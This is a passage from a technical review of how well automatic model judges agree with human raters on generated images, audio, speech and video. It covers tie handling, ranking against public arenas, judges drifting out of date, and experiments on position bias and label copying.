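People agree much less when researchers keep pairs that are close in quality. *AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, September 2026) is a benchmark for software that edits videos with sound. An instruction might be to add thunder without changing the picture, or to replace a cat with a dog in both picture and sound. Thirteen people ranked the results of several editing systems for 60 instructions, which gave 260 pairs.

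Each judge scored both results, and the one with the higher score counted as the judge's choice. If the scores were equal, the judge compared the results directly in both orders. If the judge still had no consistent preference, Kim and colleagues left the pair out, so the set is partly filtered.

| Grader | Agreement with one annotator | Agreement with the majority of the other annotators |
|---|---|---|
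| Qwen3-Omni | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 56.8% | 58.7% |
| Another annotator | 71.1% | 79.2% |

Kim and colleagues used the leave-one-out method for the right-hand column, with twelve annotators forming the majority. The gap between Qwen3-Omni and people grows from 4 points to almost 7 when measured against these less noisy labels.

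If errors are independent, two annotators who agree 71.1% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with either of them only about 82% of the time. Qwen3-Omni, with 67.0% agreement, would be right about 76% of the time.

Qwen3-Omni's 67.0% is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% on images, but much closer to the human figure. The studies use different judges and material, so filtering can't be the only reason, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the invented example. All 260 pairs also come from only 60 instructions, which leaves room for error, and the one-point differences between Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro are too small to be meaningful.

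*DRAMA-Eval*, the benchmark for acted speech from October 2026, compares generated scenes with real recordings from films, podcasts and similar sources. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, receives both versions without being told which is real, and it can declare a tie. A version wins only if the judge picks it whichever version comes first. Hu and colleagues gave the judge one point when it matched the human annotator's answer, half a point when only one of the two chose a tie, and nothing when they picked opposite versions.

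| Quality compared | Agreement with one annotator | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instructions | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Rhythm and fluency of single lines | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Expressiveness of single lines | 66.0% | 71.9% |
| Naturalness of the interaction | 73.1% | 81.6% |
| Fluency of the whole scene | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| Immersion in the scene | 69.3% | 76.2% |

The consensus is the most common human answer, and a case counts only if at least two people gave it. This is a weak form of the human filter, and agreement rises on every quality. Each consensus figure comes from only 38 to 69 cases, so the 81.6% could be off by up to 12 points.

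Half credit also makes these figures hard to compare with the others. A judge that always declared a tie would get a full point for each pair that people called a tie and half a point for every other pair. If people called 30% of the pairs a tie, that judge would score 65%, about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash on single lines.

### When "tie" is a third answer

Other studies give full credit only for the exact answer, so a judge that declares too many ties can score far below 50%. In *Judge Anything*, Pu, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o (its audio version for sound) and several Gemini models on 15 tasks with 200 pairs each. People and judges chose the first output, the second or a tie. The judges either decided directly or first worked through a checklist for the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro had drafted the checklists, and people had edited them.

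| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, checklist | Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | Gemini 1.5 Pro, checklist | Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | Gemini 2.0 Flash, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 52.0% | 70.3% | 78.0% | 94.4% | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| Image editing | 53.8% | 44.2% | 56.3% | 52.9% | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Text to audio | 31.0% | 39.9% | 52.0% | 55.3% | 44.0% | 37.4% |
| Audio editing | 59.2% | 7.1% | 63.3% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 36.5% |

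The checklist raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people to 94.4% on images made from text but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's to 30.7% on the same pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it drafted the checklists. Pu and colleagues found that judges tend to declare a tie when two outputs do equally well on the listed points, whereas people pick one based on their overall impression. This explains why GPT-4o matched people on only 7.1% of audio edits.

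Ties account for only part of GPT-4o's low agreement with the checklist. Over the ten tasks with generated images, sound or video, its agreement was 30.2%, and leaving out ties raised it only to 51.9%. Leaving out ties raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement from 64.4% to 76.0%.

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with and without ties. Each pair in their benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, has a written criterion for deciding which output is better. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labeled the pairs. They dropped 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they couldn't agree on a label.

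The annotators agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.70, far above the 0.12 that Omar and colleagues found for general image preferences. The written criteria probably explain much of the difference, because people who prefer different pictures can still agree on which one has better lighting. Each cell below gives agreement with ties included, then without them.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Text to audio |
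|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (GPT-4o-Audio for sound) | 59.3% / 69.6% | 69.9% / 73.9% | 44.5% / 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3% / 70.5% | 65.5% / 72.0% | 31.9% / 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.7% / 70.7% | 65.9% / 72.5% | – |
| HPSv2 | 63.9% / 73.7% | 55.0% / 60.9% | – |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 58.3% / 67.1% | 59.0% / 65.7% | 64.0% / 66.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's agreement with people on audio fell by almost half when it could declare a tie. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 411 audio pairs, 15 of which people called ties. When Gemini had to choose, it matched people on 241 of the other 396 pairs. With ties allowed, it matched them on 131 of all 411, so it must have declared ties in many pairs where people had a preference and it could have picked the clip they preferred.

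GPT-4o-Audio scored 53.3% on the same 396 pairs, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. The task may be especially hard because all the clips come from one generator, Tango.

Omni-RewardModel-BT did better on audio, although Jin and colleagues trained it only on preferences about text, images and video. It chose the right clip 66.4% of the time, up from 54.8% for the underlying model before this training. Some of what a model learns about comparing outputs can evidently carry over to sound.

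HPSv2, a CLIP-based score trained on human preferences, had the best result on Omni-RewardBench for images made from text, at 73.7% without ties. Some of the benchmark's images come from the same project as HPSv2, which may have helped it. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, it reached only 54.7%, well behind GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues suspect that older trained judges do poorly on this second benchmark because they learned from the output of older generators. A judge's accuracy on one set of pairs may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on newer images.

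### Pairs of speech clips

*AudioJudge*, published at the EACL conference in March 2026, tested GPT-4o-Audio on six questions about pairs of speech clips. Two people who had not helped label the original data answered the same questions. The table compares the model's and the two people's answers with the original labels.

| Question | Basic prompt | Best prompt | New annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
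| Do the two pronunciations match? | 46.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Which clip has the faster speech? | 46.9% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Which synthetic English clip sounds more natural? | 70.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Which Mandarin clip has better quality? | 70.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| Which synthetic Thai clip has better pronunciation? | 65.5% | 64.0% | 77.5% |

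The best prompt in *AudioJudge* joins the two clips into one recording and puts four worked examples, also joined together, before it. On average, this raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.9%, compared with 76.2% for people. The 66.9% figure is slightly optimistic because the paper compared many prompts on these same questions and kept the one with the best average.

GPT-4o-Audio matched the new annotators on the naturalness of English speech but did far worse at identifying which clip was faster. Speed is measurable, so differences in taste can't explain that failure. The model apparently doesn't detect differences in speed reliably.

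An automatic judge can also outscore the new annotators. MOSANET+, a network trained on listeners' average ratings, scored 85.0% on the naturalness of English speech, compared with 71.0% for people. A trained model can predict an average better than one more listener can. On Thai clips, which were unlike its training data, MOSANET+ scored only 62.5%.

### What a choice tests that a closed question does not

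GPT-4o gave the same answer as people 93.5% of the time on MMMG's closed questions about images, but agreed with them only 60.3% of the time when choosing between two images made from text in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Correcting for chance widens the gap to roughly 0.87 against 0.21, where 0 is guessing. The way the benchmarks selected their items exaggerates this difference, because MMMG dropped tasks that judges couldn't grade, while Multimodal RewardBench 2 dropped pairs that judges found easy.

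The rest of the difference comes largely from the judge's task. A judge could correctly answer every closed question about the sharp photo of two dogs and the blurry one of three, and still pick the sharp photo when most people prefer the blurry one, which has the right number of dogs. Only the paired choice tests whether the judge weighs sharpness against number as people do.

The results for image editing support this. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 84.6% of the time on edits that mostly involve lettering, but only 68.5% of the time on edits that combine several pictures. A misspelled word often decides which poster is better, and a closed question would catch it. When the task is to blend two or three photos, the better result depends more on how several small faults add up.

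Annotators disagreed more when choosing between two outputs than when answering closed questions. Two annotators gave the same answer to 98.0% of MMMG's image questions, but made the same choice in 71.1% of AVENUE's comparisons. A benchmark made up of closed questions would miss most of that disagreement.

Choosing the better of two outputs doesn't show whether either is good. If both photos have the wrong number of dogs, one still wins, and the automatic judge gets full credit for picking it.

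## Ranking whole models, and how agreement changes over time

Developers who run a benchmark usually want to know which generator is better, so they average a judge's grades over hundreds or thousands of outputs. A judge that is often wrong about single outputs can still put generators in the right order because averaging cancels random errors, though it doesn't cancel errors that favor one generator.

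Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's for 60% of prompts, and two judges agree with people equally often:

| | Judge with random errors | Judge that favors B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when people prefer A | 68% | 58% |
| Right when people prefer B | 68% | 83% |
| Agreement over all pairs | 68% | 68% |
| Share of pairs in which the judge picks A | 53.6% | 41.6% |

The judge with random errors still puts A ahead, though by less than people do. With 100 prompts it would rank A first about three times out of four, and with 2,000 almost every time. The other judge tends to pick images in B's style, so it ranks B first, and adding prompts makes that wrong result more certain. A researcher can't tell from the overall agreement rate which kind of judge they have.

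### Judges against public votes

Researchers usually test a ranking by comparing it with the ranking from an arena, a public website where visitors see two outputs for the same prompt and vote for the better one without knowing which models made them. The best known is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Its image leaderboards have collected millions of votes on more than 50 models, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

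Arenas turn votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A program looks for the ratings *R* that best explain all the votes under the rule

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If model A wins 60% of the votes, it leads by 70 points. If the judge with random errors voted in place of people, A's lead would shrink to 25 points.

Arena ratings are an imperfect reference. *GenAI Arena* (2024) points out that reliable ratings require many votes, and that a model can be rated too highly if it is mostly compared with weak ones.

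*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaced human voters with an open VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, to compare outputs from 14 image-editing models. In a separate test, this judge picked the same output as people in only 68.0% of pairs. Its ranking still had a Spearman correlation with LMArena's of 0.87 for simple edits and 0.80 for edits that require some reasoning.

For edits that combine several pictures, the correlation was only 0.50. The judge's accuracy on single pairs was almost the same there as for simple edits (66.3% against 68.1%), so random errors probably don't explain the drop. Much of it comes from one generator, GPT Image 1, which the judge ranked second and the voters eighth among the nine that both had graded. Without it, the correlation would be 0.79. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to LMArena's simpler prompts. If they are right, GPT Image 1 may be better at combining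 pictures than its LMArena rating suggests. But the judge may also favor its images, and comparing the judge's ranking with LMArena's can't show which explanation is correct.

Li and colleagues also compared two rankings of seven editors with LMArena's. The ranking built from paired choices had a correlation of 0.86, and the one built from numerical ratings had a correlation of 0.36. The answer format is only one possible reason for the gap, because the choices came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the ratings came from GPT-4.1, and six of the seven ratings were taken from other papers.

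### MMMG and GenEval on nine models

The MMMG paper compares its benchmark with Chatbot Arena on nine image generators. It reports a Spearman correlation of 0.561 for MMMG and 0.460 for GenEval, and concludes that MMMG ranks models more like people do. Calculating the correlations from the paper's published scores gives different values. In the table below, ranks are in parentheses, and the last two columns show the squared difference between a generator's benchmark rank and its arena rank.

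| Generator | Arena | MMMG | GenEval | Squared difference, MMMG | Squared difference, GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image | 1126 (1) | 0.707 (1) | 0.808 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Imagen 3 | 1064 (2) | 0.474 (5) | 0.707 (4) | 9 | 4 |
| Recraft V3 | 1018 (3) | 0.441 (6) | 0.732 (3) | 9 | 0 |
| Ideogram 2 | 1011 (4) | 0.508 (4) | 0.615 (7) | 0 | 9 |
| Luma Photon | 997 (5) | 0.587 (3) | 0.738 (2) | 4 | 9 |
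| Gemini 2 Image | 996 (6) | 0.592 (2) | 0.669 (5) | 16 | 1 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 992 (7) | 0.431 (7) | 0.588 (9) | 0 | 4 |
| DALL-E 3 | 978 (8) | 0.352 (8) | 0.627 (6) | 0 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 911 (9) | 0.332 (9) | 0.591 (8) | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | 38 | 32 |

With no ties, the Spearman correlation follows directly from these sums:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{MMMG}} = 1-\frac{6\times 38}{720} = 0.68, \qquad \rho_{\text{GenEval}} = 1-\frac{6\times 32}{720} = 0.73$$

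The order is therefore the reverse of the paper's. The printed figures aren't Pearson correlations either, since those would be 0.74 for MMMG and 0.78 for GenEval. For the other two benchmarks, DrawBench and GenAI-Bench, the printed values are 0.444 and 0.418, but their scores give 0.62 for both. The printed values may come from an earlier set of scores.

*MMMG* suggests from its lead that a reliable judge may matter more for ranking than realistic prompts do. The recalculated figures don't support that, but they don't show that GenEval is better either. Dropping only Gemini 2 Image would put MMMG ahead again, 0.79 to 0.69. With nine models, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some of the arena's ranks are also close to arbitrary, because Luma Photon, Gemini 2 Image and FLUX 1.1 Pro are within five points of one another, and a five-point lead means winning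 about 50.7% of votes.

### What an arena rewards

Even a perfect judge of text relevance wouldn't reproduce an arena's ranking, because visitors write their own prompts and vote for the picture they prefer, which may not be the one that follows the prompt more closely.

Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between scores on GenOlympiad, the benchmark that marks its evidence on the image, and ratings from Artificial Analysis's Image Arena, LMArena and Design Arena. Nano Banana Pro was one clear exception. It led the specialized image generators on GenOlympiad with 40.0 points out of 100, against 29.6 for GPT-Image-2.5, but was only in the middle of the arena rankings.

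Taste may explain part of this. GPT-4.1, judging looks, gave Nano Banana Pro 5.08 out of 10 and GPT-Image-2.5 5.51. The contrast is sharper for GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing the code for a web page. It ranked first on GenOlympiad, a benchmark of hard constraints, with a score of 56.1, far above either image generator. But it scored only 4.61 for looks, so voters in an arena might well not rank it first.

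### When the outputs sound alike

Averaging also helps less when the systems barely differ. In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 32 system configurations on Omni-StoryBench, a benchmark from September 2026 built from children's picture books. Each system receives one page and a description of the next, then has to produce the next page's illustration, its narration, and a line spoken by one of the characters. Three judge models grade each kind of output from 1 to 10 on four criteria, and three more grade the page as a whole.

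The judges graded 900 pages per system, and 24 people rated outputs for ten of those pages. The table gives the alpha among the people, followed by Spearman correlations. The ranges in the alpha column cover the four criteria, and those in the other columns cover the three pairs of judges.

| Output | Alpha among people | Between judges, single outputs | Between judges, whole systems | Judges' average and people, whole systems |
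|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narration | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Illustration | 0.72 to 0.84 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Speech | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.35 | 0.40 to 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Whole page | 0.48 to 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.88 |

For whole pages, judges that agreed only moderately on single outputs ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Agreement was lowest for speech in every column. Two speech judges' scores had a correlation of 0.11 on single clips, and their rankings correlated at only 0.40 even after averaging over 900 pages. The three speech judges also used the scale very differently, with average scores of 8.3, 5.9 and 4.7.

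Hyeon and colleagues consider two explanations. The speech may really be similar across systems, or the judges may miss differences in emotion and delivery. The first has good support, since 22 of the 32 configurations use one of the same two speech generators and 73% of the human scores for speech were a 7 or an 8, but the judges may also be missing differences.

Agreement also depends on how many pages the judges' averages cover. On speech, the judges' correlation with people falls from 0.72 to 0.55 when the averages cover only the ten pages that people rated.

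The high correlations for the other outputs partly reflect how far apart the systems are. People gave an average of 7.8 to systems in which a large language model directs separate generators, and 4.6 to single models that produce everything. Almost any sensible judge would put those groups in the right order. But the top two systems differ by only 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05, and only 8 of the 31 neighboring pairs in the ranking differ reliably after a correction for multiple tests. These results account only for uncertainty from the choice of pages. Different judges would add more, and the leading system changed from one set of judges to another.

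### GenEval's judge falls behind

A judge that agreed with people when it was new may not agree with them on the output of later generators. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed this for the original GenEval, whose object detector had matched annotators on 83% of images in 2023.

The study used 7,742 images from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator made one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, and six of them made a second set from longer, rewritten prompts, which newer generators often use internally. Three people annotated each image, for 23,226 annotations in total. Annotators judged whether the image matched the prompt and, separately, whether the objects were well formed, so that they wouldn't mark down a match for looking bad. All three agreed on the label for 85.1% of the images, and the majority decided the rest.

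The table shows the percentage of images that passed according to GenEval and according to people.

| Generator | GenEval, original prompts | People, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
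| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Papers on new generators often report gains of 2 to 3 points on this benchmark, so an error that large can easily change which one looks best. The error also hid that the test had become too easy. People passed about 95% or more of the images that each of the last four generators in the table made from rewritten prompts.

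How much GenEval's errors affect the ranking depends on which generators are included. For the original prompts, the published scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between GenEval and people, because the gaps between old and new generators are much larger than the errors. GenEval still ranked Gemini third, while people ranked it first. For the six generators with rewritten prompts, the correlation is only 0.09. Human scores for the top four are within 2 points of one another, so people can't rank them reliably on this test, and GenEval's order mostly reflects its errors.

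Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to the judge's training data. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs in which dining tables are usually seen from above with chairs or people around them. The detector recognized a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook a good one from Bagel for a bench. The CLIP model that checks colors has the same problem with images unlike its training data.

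Some of the gap would have appeared even if the judge's error rate had stayed constant. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 15% of correct images and wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect ones, which is close to how often it disagreed with annotators in 2023. It would then give Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of about 45, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Gemini produces few incorrect images that the judge could wrongly accept, so its score would be about 80, or 13 points below the human one. On this rough calculation, unfamiliar images need to explain only the remaining 5 points. Either way, the benchmark's 2023 agreement rate was a poor guide to its scores in 2025.

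### Soft-TIFA

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts made from templates. Half of its 40 kinds of object come from outside COCO. Each prompt has between 3 and 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. Human annotators judged that the best generator got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

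The new judge, Soft-TIFA, combines TIFA's list of questions with VQAScore's use of probabilities:

1. A template turns each atom into a question, so no language model can leave part of the prompt out.
2. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at the image, and the program reads off the probability *P* that the VLM assigns to the right answer.
3. The program averages the probabilities over the *N* atoms in one of two ways:

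$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i), \qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i)\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean (GM) penalizes a single failure more. For three atoms with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the AM is 0.67 and the GM is 0.45.

For half of the benchmark, Kamath and colleagues compared the scores with human verdicts on whole prompts. Only one person graded each image, because three people had all agreed on 91% of a pilot sample. The table gives each judge's AUC, where guessing would score 50%.

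| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, GM | 94.5% |
| Soft-TIFA, AM | 93.0% |
| VQAScore with Qwen3-VL | 92.4% |
| TIFA with Qwen3-VL | 91.6% |
| VQAScore with GPT-4o | 91.2% |

A judge with a high AUC orders images well, but its average score can still differ from the share of correct images. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the average GM was 44.6%, while people found 31.0% of its images fully correct. That 13.6-point gap is not much smaller than the one that discredited GenEval, though here the score is too high.

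The formula explains much of this. If nine atoms have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.10, GM is 0.79, but people count the image as wrong. GM is therefore better for comparing generators than for estimating how often one succeeds. AM came much closer to the human figure for atoms. For Gemini, AM was 82.8% and the human figure was 84.4%.

Soft-TIFA can drift too. Kamath and colleagues ran it and VQAScore with three VLMs, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. VQAScore agreed well with people on generators older than the VLM it used, and less well on newer ones. The drop was smaller with Soft-TIFA, possibly because a question about one object is easier to answer for an unfamiliar image than a question about the whole scene. Kamath and colleagues warn that a larger change in images could still cause the same problem. Their data can't show how well Qwen3-VL will agree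 with people on generators newer than itself, since all eight generators they tested came out before it.

### Judges that change or disappear

GenEval's detector at least stayed the same, so anyone can rerun it and measure its errors. Companies that offer a judge over the internet can update it without notice or withdraw it. Kamath and colleagues warn that this could happen to GPT-4o, which several image benchmarks depend on, and recommend open models instead.

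MMMG used GPT-4o as a judge under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to whichever version OpenAI was offering under that name at the time. Two research groups grading the same image a month apart could therefore be using different judges. The 93.5% agreement with people applies to the version MMMG tested. Once OpenAI withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the test or grade a new generator with the same judge. Researchers can still recheck the original result if the developers saved the images, the human labels and the judge's answers.

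A replacement judge needs its own comparison with human annotators, and it should regrade the images the previous judge graded. Otherwise, a higher score for a new generator could just mean that the new judge is more lenient.

An open model with fixed weights avoids these problems but can still fall behind newer images, as GenEval's detector did. To catch this, people can label a fresh sample from current generators now and then. The sample needn't be large. With 200 images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the margin of error on the gap between GenEval and human judgment would have been about 6 points, small enough to reveal the 17.7-point gap.

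## Experiments on what the judges respond to

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason, for instance by grading how easy the prompt looks and ignoring the output. A correlation doesn't reveal this, but an experiment can. Researchers can hold the output or its quality fixed, change something else, such as the order of two clips or the wording of the question, and check whether the grade changes. They can also change only the clip and check that the grade changes accordingly.

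### Music judges without the music

In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran four such tests on five open audio-language models. They used all 2,748 clips in MusicEval, which come from 31 generators. Fourteen music experts had rated the clips from 1 to 5 for musical quality and for relevance to the prompt.

Across all clips, one expert's quality ratings have a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the mean of the other experts' ratings, but among clips from a single generator the correlation is only 0.25. Experts evidently agree much more about which generators are good than about which clips from the same generator are best.

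The table shows how the judges did on musical quality. All columns except "Same slot" give Spearman correlations with the experts. The wording test used 300 of the clips.

| Judge | With audio | Without audio | Average per generator | Same slot in both orders | Three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 95% | −0.04 to 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 69% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
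| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 78% | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 99% | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 25% | 0.12 to 0.24 |

In the first test, the judges received the usual instructions and prompt but no clip. This would expose a judge that just repeats the prompt and agrees with it, as Qwen2.5-Omni did with the droning motor. Their correlations with the experts' ratings fell to between 0.01 and 0.05. For comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the experts' ratings of other generators' clips to estimate how well the prompt alone predicts a rating, and got 0.08. Most of the judges' modest agreement with the experts therefore depends on the audio.

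The second test replaced each clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt. A regression then separates the influence of the two clips:

$$z_{\text{judge}} = \beta_1\, z_{\text{played}} + \beta_2\, z_{\text{replaced}} + \text{error}$$

Here *z_judge* is the judge's rating, *z_played* is the experts' rating of the clip the judge received, and *z_replaced* is their rating of the clip it would otherwise have received, all in standard deviations. If the judge responds to the audio, β₁ should be larger than β₂. For relevance, β₁ was larger for all five judges. For quality, it was clearly larger only for Audio Flamingo 3 (0.17 against 0.07) and Qwen3-Omni (0.24 against 0.07). The other three gained a little from the audio in the first test, so they may respond to it too weakly for the second test to detect.

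Qwen3-Omni matched the experts best on single clips, but its quality score seems to measure relevance more than quality. Among clips from the same generator, its quality score depended strongly on the experts' relevance rating (coefficient 0.37) and hardly at all on their quality rating (0.07). Pairing the same music with the wrong prompt lowered Qwen3-Omni's quality rating by 1.05 points out of 5, and the other judges' quality ratings by at most 0.11.

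One possible remedy is to leave the prompt out when asking judges about quality, as Cottage did with its human raters. On SongEval, where the judges received no prompts, Qwen3-Omni's correlation with the experts was 0.67. This only weakly supports the idea, because SongEval's songs also vary more in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Qwen3-Omni, the best judge of single clips, may be a poor choice for comparing generators. Among clips from one generator, its correlation was 0.30, about the same as another expert's. For the generators' average scores, it was 0.36, compared with 0.98 for an expert. Audio Flamingo 3 reached 0.73 on those averages, although its correlation on single clips was lower than Qwen3-Omni's. With only 31 generators, the two judges' margins of error overlap, but Qwen3-Omni's errors evidently don't cancel out when averaged.

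### The order of the clips and the wording of the question

For the third test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski joined two clips made from the same prompt, asked each judge which had the better musical quality, then asked again with the clips in the opposite order. A judge with a real preference picks the same clip both times, while one that guesses at random picks the same position half the time. The four smaller judges picked the same position in 69% to 99% of 600 pairs. Music Flamingo almost always chose whichever clip came second.

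Qwen3-Omni picked the same slot less often when the experts saw a large difference in quality (19% of pairs) than when they saw a small one (30%). For the four smaller judges, the size of the difference barely affected how often they did so. Joining the clips into one file didn't cause the habit, at least for the two smaller judges that could also take them as separate files. With separate files, Qwen2.5-Omni picked the same slot more often, in 77% of pairs.

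Even when a judge always picks the second clip, its probabilities may contain useful information. Suppose it gives the second slot a probability of 0.95 when clip X is there and 0.85 when clip Y is there. Both answers are "second", but the average probability for X is (0.95 + 0.15)/2 = 0.55, so X wins narrowly. With this averaging, Music Flamingo agreed with the experts on 66% of pairs, about as often as Qwen3-Omni. Averaging didn't help Audio Flamingo 3, which stayed at 50%, but when it rated the clips one at a time, its scores put 66% of the pairs in the experts' order. Comparing two clips is therefore not always more reliable than rating them separately, although it was for the speech judges in *AudioJudge*.

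The fourth test compared three wordings of the same request for a rating from 1 to 5. Depending on the wording, Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts' quality ratings on all 2,748 clips ranged from 0.00 to 0.25, and Qwen3-Omni's from 0.13 to 0.31. For relevance, Qwen3-Omni's correlation was 0.34 or 0.35 with every wording, possibly because "does it match the prompt" is less open to interpretation than "is it good".

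Modrzejewski and Radzikowski conclude that, for four of the five models, the wording of the instructions matters as much as the choice of judge. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than that. On the 300 clips that all the judges rated with every wording, the best and worst judges' correlations differed by 0.20, while changing the wording shifted each of those four models' correlations by 0.12 to 0.22. Most of these shifts are smaller than 0.20, but the sample is too small to rule out that the two effects are equal. A difference of 0.1 in correlation between two music judges in different papers could easily come from their instructions.

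A judge's rating can also depend on its earlier answers. When the researchers asked for the probability that a clip matched its prompt and then for a rating, three of the four smaller judges mostly based the rating on the probability they had just written. Their agreement with the experts didn't improve.

### Speech judges that copy a label

Some methods give a speech judge extra information along with the clip, such as the output of another program. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether six judges treat this information as a hint or copy it. Two of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-Audio, are closed commercial models.

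The judges had to identify which of eight emotions was expressed in each of 240 acted recordings. Gemini-3-Flash was right 47% of the time from the audio alone, and 80% of the time from a written description without the audio that included an emotion classifier's label. The classifier itself is also right on 80% of the recordings. When the researchers gave Gemini-3-Flash the audio with a wrong label, its accuracy fell to 10%. GPT-Audio's fell from 29% to 0%. Of the six judges, only Audio Flamingo 3 stayed above 10%, at 38%.

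When the same test used languages instead of emotions, however, the four judges that could reliably recognize a language from the audio ignored the wrong label almost every time. Extra information is therefore most likely to mislead judges on questions they can't answer from the audio, and researchers are most likely to supply it for those same questions.

The position of a wrong emotion label also affected how often GPT-Audio repeated it. The model repeated the label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the grading instructions.

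Park and colleagues also swapped the order of two clips. Gemini-3-Flash picked the same slot in both orders for 5% of pairs when one clip was clean and the other noisy, but for 42% when it had to choose the more natural speech. GPT-Audio did so for 97% and 76% of these pairs, respectively. Sending it the two clips separately reduced this to 61% and 42%, but it was still no more accurate than guessing. Separate clips made Gemini-3-Flash much worse at one task, deciding which of two clips had the same speaker as a reference recording. It picked the same slot in 17% of cases with joined clips and in every case with separate ones.

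In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) kept a speaker's words fixed and changed only the tone of voice. The judge received one recording and had to choose which of two spoken replies suited it. A judge that relied only on the words would be right half the time. Gemini-3-Pro was right 55% of the time. When it received both recordings and had to match each with its reply, its accuracy rose to 84%. It could evidently detect the difference in tone but rarely used it when grading a single recording, which is how a judge would normally work. GPT-4o scored 54% with one recording and 57% with both, so the direct comparison didn't help it much. Five people who tried a sample of the single recordings scored between 62% and 100%.

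### Irrelevant cues in edited images

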